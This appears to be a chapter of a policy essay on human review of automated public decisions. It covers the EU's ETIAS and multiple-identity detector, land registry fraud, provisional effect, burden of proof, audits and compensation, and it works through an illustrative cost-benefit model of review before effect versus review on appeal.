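A legislature that requires a qualified reviewer still has to decide which cases she sees, whether the machine's answer takes effect before she reviews it, what evidence she gets, and who is liable when she and the machine are both wrong. Each option takes money or time, or lets some mistakes through.

### Software that can approve but not refuse

An agency can save reviewers a lot of time by letting software approve applications and leaving every refusal to a person. Anthropic's policy allows this for a few decisions that wholly favour the person concerned. The EU plans to do the same for travellers with the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Visitors from countries such as the United States and Britain, who need no visa for a short stay, will have to get an authorisation online before they travel. The authorisation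 will cost €20 and generally last three years (Donmez, 2026, *EU again pushes back ETIAS travel authorization scheme, with launch date uncertain*).

The chapter on the *Creation of the application file and examination of the application* in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out how applications for travel authorisation are decided. A central system checks the applicant's data against other databases for "hits". If it finds none, it issues the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, staff check whether the record behind the hit matches the applicant. If they confirm the match or still doubt who the applicant is, officials in a national unit examine the application by hand and grant or refuse it.

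The best part of this design may be that ETIAS staff must check whose record it is, as a separate step, before anybody considers what it means. Nobody asked the caseworker who ended Ana Ferreira's benefit whose salary was in the file. Some ETIAS hits come from risk indicators, which describe a type of traveller, not a named person, and the regulation forbids officials to decide automatically on those.

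Automatic approval is fairly safe here because an authorisation doesn't guarantee entry. As Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju* notes, border police will still check the traveller's passport and the other conditions of entry. An official who reviewed the applications without hits would also have little information beyond the form.

The rule determines who may refuse an application, but not how carefully that official examines it. Under a 2021 European Union decision, the staff's software should always display the time left before each deadline. That should stop applications from getting lost, but a hurried official who sees the hit before hearing from the traveller can still just agree with it.

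Nobody can measure how often this happens, because ETIAS isn't operating yet. In November 2026 its official website still wasn't accepting applications, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. The launch was first planned for November 2023. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has since announced that it will happen in 2027, without giving a date, and Poland is reportedly preparing for it to start between April and June.

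The EU isn't extending automatic approval to everyone. Its revised visa database will also run automated searches, but *Fahrplan für Interoperabilität*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org, says the issuing state will examine any hits by hand and decide whether to grant the visa. The article says member states have until early 2030 to introduce the revised database.

### When an approval takes something from someone else

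If a rule sends only refusals to officials, a program could register a fraudster as the owner of the claimant's house without human review. Registration is a favourable decision for the fraudster, who applied for it. The claimant would lose her home, but because she hasn't applied for anything, there is no refusal for an official to review.

A safer rule would let software approve an application only if nobody else loses by it. A land registry would then send transfers of ownership to a person and leave paid-off mortgages to the software. Checking all 1,780,393 applications that Denmark's land registration court completed in 2024 would cost about €53 million at an invented price of €30 a review. Checking only the 138,924 documents that transferred ownership would cost about €4.2 million.

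A reviewer can't expose a competent forger by rereading the form. The reviewer would have to contact the current owner through an address or telephone number that the registry already held, because the forger will have supplied his own. This check would probably take longer than rereading the form, and cost more than €30.

### Sorting doubtful links between identity records

In a second EU system, people settle doubts about identity. The EU keeps separate databases on visas, asylum seekers, border crossings and wanted persons, and one person may appear in several of them under different names. The multiple-identity detector will link records that seem to be related. According to eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, each link has one of four colours. A yellow link is a possible match found by the software, which a person must investigate before the link becomes final. A white link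 means the records belong to one person who has a legitimate reason for the differences. A green link means they belong to different people with similar names, and a red link means someone is using more than one identity without justification.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) defines a yellow link more exactly, as one where the detector has found both a similarity and a significant discrepancy. Two visitors called Ana Ferreira with the same birth date but different fingerprints would fit this description. An official would compare their records and turn the link green. If one woman had changed her surname when she married, her fingerprints would match but her names would not, and the official could turn that link white. These options let the official do much more than choose between merging the records and cancelling.

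Under this definition, an impostor who has given the same false name everywhere produces no discrepancy, so his records get no yellow link and staff won't review them. As a further safeguard for people with red links, the regulations forbid authorities to impose any legal consequence on a person solely because a red link exists. Authorities have to rely on the data behind the link.

The detector isn't in operation either. It was still in testing at the end of 2024. The search portal it works with started on 12 June 2026 under *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1155* (2026), but that decision didn't start the detector. eu-LISA's *Single Programming Document 2026–2028* schedules the detector's connections to the wanted-persons and border-crossing databases for 2027. Frontex, the EU's border agency, will process yellow links during a transitional period, and eu-LISA is considering a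 central system for resolving them. Nobody has published an estimate of how many yellow links there will be, so it's hard to tell whether officials will investigate each one properly or spend only a few seconds on it.

### Delaying the harm

Provisional effect means that, until the person has had a fair chance to object, a determination has only consequences the institution can easily undo. For example, HMRC later began giving families a month to reply before stopping their Child Benefit. This costs a month's benefit for each family that really has emigrated.

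A land registry could mark a new owner's entry as provisional for two weeks and not protect anyone who relies on it to buy or lend during that time. In Denmark, a bank can rely on a new entry within a minute. A two-week wait would give the previous owner time to notice a forgery, but it would also delay every honest buyer who needs a mortgage. To delay fewer buyers, a registry could use provisional entries only when an application is unusual, such as when the seller has recently changed her contact details.

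Under EU data protection law, someone who contests the accuracy of her data can have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. The benefits agency could then keep the merged Ferreira record but generally could not act on it, although the law has exceptions, including one for important public interests. The European Commission's *Interoperability* (2026) describes a web portal where people can ask for this restriction or a correction once an authority has told them about a link between their records.

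Making an automated decision provisional achieves little if it becomes final when someone doesn't reply, because some people may never have received the letter. If an agency gets no answer, it could telephone or try a different address before a person decides.

### Who has to prove what

When neither side can prove where a family lives or which of two records is right, the side with the burden of proof loses. Institutions often place that burden on the person because that is cheaper for them.

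If HMRC had needed to show that a claimant had probably lost her entitlement before suspending her Child Benefit, a missing return flight would not have been enough evidence, because 59% of the suspended claims turned out to be eligible. In the pilot, where staff searched payroll records first, 61% were ineligible, so the evidence would just have met the standard. The rule would therefore have forced HMRC to keep the payroll check it dropped.

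The drawback is that some people will keep money they aren't entitled to, since an agency can't easily prove that a family has moved to Spain. A compromise is to make the institution search its own records first and then ask the person for one thing she can readily supply. Texas could have checked the citizenship documents in its own licensing offices before it asked voters to find theirs. Telangana put the burden in about the worst place, on any official who wanted to overrule the program.

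### One correction for every copy

A person can win her case and still have the same wrong entry in five other databases. To prevent this, the office that owns a record needs a list of every institution that has received it. When the office corrects the record, it sends the correction to all of them, and each one confirms that it has changed its copy and reviewed any action it took because of the error.

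The GDPR already requires part of this. An organisation that corrects someone's data must tell each recipient of that data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But telling a bank that two different people are named Ana Ferreira doesn't reopen the account it closed. A useful duty would require the bank to reconsider the closure without waiting for the customer to ask.

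The official who discovers the error also needs a way to start a correction, which border staff using Helios lacked for over a year. The EU's web portal will give travellers one place to start, but the Commission says records in the shared identity store remain separated by the system that owns them. A traveller may therefore still need corrections from several owners.

A single correction point is risky because it would spread a false correction as quickly as a true one. Somebody who stole the nurse's login could change her address everywhere at once. The office should keep the old entry, log who changed it, and warn her at her previous address.

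### Independent reviewers and random audits

The office that entered a record often knows most about it and can correct it fastest. This is presumably why Article 25 of the European Union's ETIAS regulation assigns a hit on a traveller's application to the country whose data produced it, if only one country's data did. But that country's officials may then have to admit that their own office made the mistake. A traveller they refuse can appeal in the same country, under its national law.

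An outside reviewer, such as a tribunal, has no mistake of its own to defend, but it takes longer and knows less about the database. A legislature could give the record's owner a week to correct obvious errors, after which the case would go to the reviewer automatically, so that the claimant doesn't have to complain twice. The reviewer must also be able to order a change to the record. Otherwise a claimant could win and the record could still stay wrong, as Bala Devi's pension record did after she gave sworn statements that she was alive.

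Neither kind of reviewer sees mistakes that nobody reports. People rarely appeal against a decision in their favour, and some who lose don't know why or have given up. An agency can find these errors by checking a random sample of all its decisions. If auditors investigate 400 randomly chosen refusals and find 16 wrong, the sample's error rate is 4%, and the rate for all refusals is probably between 2% and 6%.

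The auditors need better evidence than the original reviewers had, or they will repeat their mistakes. Election officials use paper ballots for this, and a benefits agency might have to telephone people or visit them, as India's Supreme Court required for Telangana's ration cards. Calls and visits are expensive, and they bother people who have done nothing suspicious.

An agency can test its reviewers as well as the program by adding cases with known errors, unmarked, to the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. Few agencies today know what share of errors their reviewers catch.

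### Paying for mistakes

By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation, or about 23 pence for each of the roughly 14,000 claimants it had confirmed as eligible. An automatic payment would reach people who don't know they can ask for compensation. At a hypothetical rate of £5 for each day without benefit, compensating all 14,000 for a month's suspension would have cost £2.1 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved.

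If compensation came out of the budget of the department that runs the software, its managers would have a reason to search the payroll records first. But they might also come to treat it as an ordinary running cost, particularly if the rate is low.

Whether people are compensated also depends on what they must prove. The Commission says the EU's interoperability rules guarantee compensation for damage from unlawful processing, but a traveller who misses a funeral because of an honest mistake may struggle to show that anyone acted unlawfully. The English land registry, by contrast, compensates people without requiring them to prove fault.

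### When is a review worth its cost?

If 4% of a program's refusals are wrong and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant €20,000, the average harm is €800 per refusal. These numbers are invented, but an agency would have to measure the real ones.

The agency considers having someone review every refusal before it takes effect. A review costs €30. Reviewers also wrongly reverse 1% of the correct refusals, and each of these mistakes costs €5,000. The average cost of review is therefore 30 + (0.96 × 0.01 × 5,000) = €78 per refusal. If the reviewers catch a share *c* of the program's errors, the net benefit in euros is

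800*c* − 78

Review costs the agency €78. It saves €400 if reviewers catch half the errors but only €40 if they catch 5%, in which case the agency would do better without it. Reviewers must catch just under 10% of the errors for the savings to cover the cost.

A high catch rate isn't enough if reviewers also reverse too many correct decisions. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, volunteers corrected about a quarter of the system's errors but also rejected roughly 16% of its right answers. Reviewers who did the same here would save about €200 per refusal and cost about €800, nearly all of it from wrong reversals. The volunteers were amateurs working with difficult photographs, and an agency that measured its reviewers' mistakes wouldn't keep people who performed like this for long.

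Suppose the agency reviews a refusal only if someone appeals, and only one in five of the people wrongly refused does so. Even if all of these people won immediately, appeals would save at most €160 per refusal. More realistically, nine in ten might win, because they bring new evidence, but only after a quarter of the harm has happened. Appeals would then save 0.04 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 15,000 = €108 per refusal. If one in twenty of the people correctly refused also appealed, reviews and wrong reversals would cost only about €4 per refusal.

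| Arrangement | Saving per refusal | Cost per refusal | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before effect, catching 50% of errors | €400 | €78 | €322 |
| Review before effect, catching 5% of errors | €40 | €78 | −€38 |
| Review on appeal, one in five appeals | €108 | €4 | €104 |
| Review on appeal, three in five appeal | €324 | €5 | €319 |

On these numbers, reviewing every refusal works better than waiting for appeals only if the reviewers catch more than about 23% of the errors. Persuading three in five of the wrongly refused to appeal, as in the last row, would do almost as much good as a reviewer who catches half the errors. An agency might achieve this by sending a clear letter, staffing a telephone line and not asking for documents it already has.

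These averages don't show how the losses are distributed. The four in five who don't appeal get nothing from the third arrangement, and they may be the people with the least money or education. A government could reasonably pay more to protect them than the averages alone would justify. The result also depends on the error rate. If the program were wrong in only one refusal in a thousand, even a perfect reviewer would save €20 per refusal, less than the €30 a review costs.

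### Matching the arrangement to the decision

Human review before a decision takes effect is most valuable when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a deportation or the loss of a home. It also suits approvals that would take something from a third party who may not know about the application. In both cases, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the file, so the agency should contact the person who stands to lose before it decides. Otherwise the review delays the decision but gives that person little protection.

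Review on appeal works better when the agency or company can correct a mistake quickly and completely, and when the person affected has the relevant evidence. For example, a platform that hides a holiday video can restore it the same afternoon. The person must also know that a decision has been made and be able to bear the loss while she waits. If she needs her pension to buy food this week, an appeal next month is too late, even if she is sure to win.

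Automatic finality, where nobody can overturn the machine's decision, suits a narrower group of very frequent decisions in which the evidence is complete and undisputed. One example is recording when a deed reaches a land registry. That time can determine which of two buyers has priority, so a buyer might bribe a clerk who could alter it. The registry still needs some remedy for a faulty clock, such as compensation or a separate correction that leaves the original time visible.

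Volume often conflicts with the other considerations. Texas checked more than 18 million voters, far too many for officials to examine individually, yet a citizen who loses her registration just before an election can't get her vote back afterwards. The state could have let software clear everyone whose citizenship was confirmed by existing state records. Officials could then have contacted the people on the much shorter list that remained, leaving each of them on the roll until someone had established that she wasn't a citizen.
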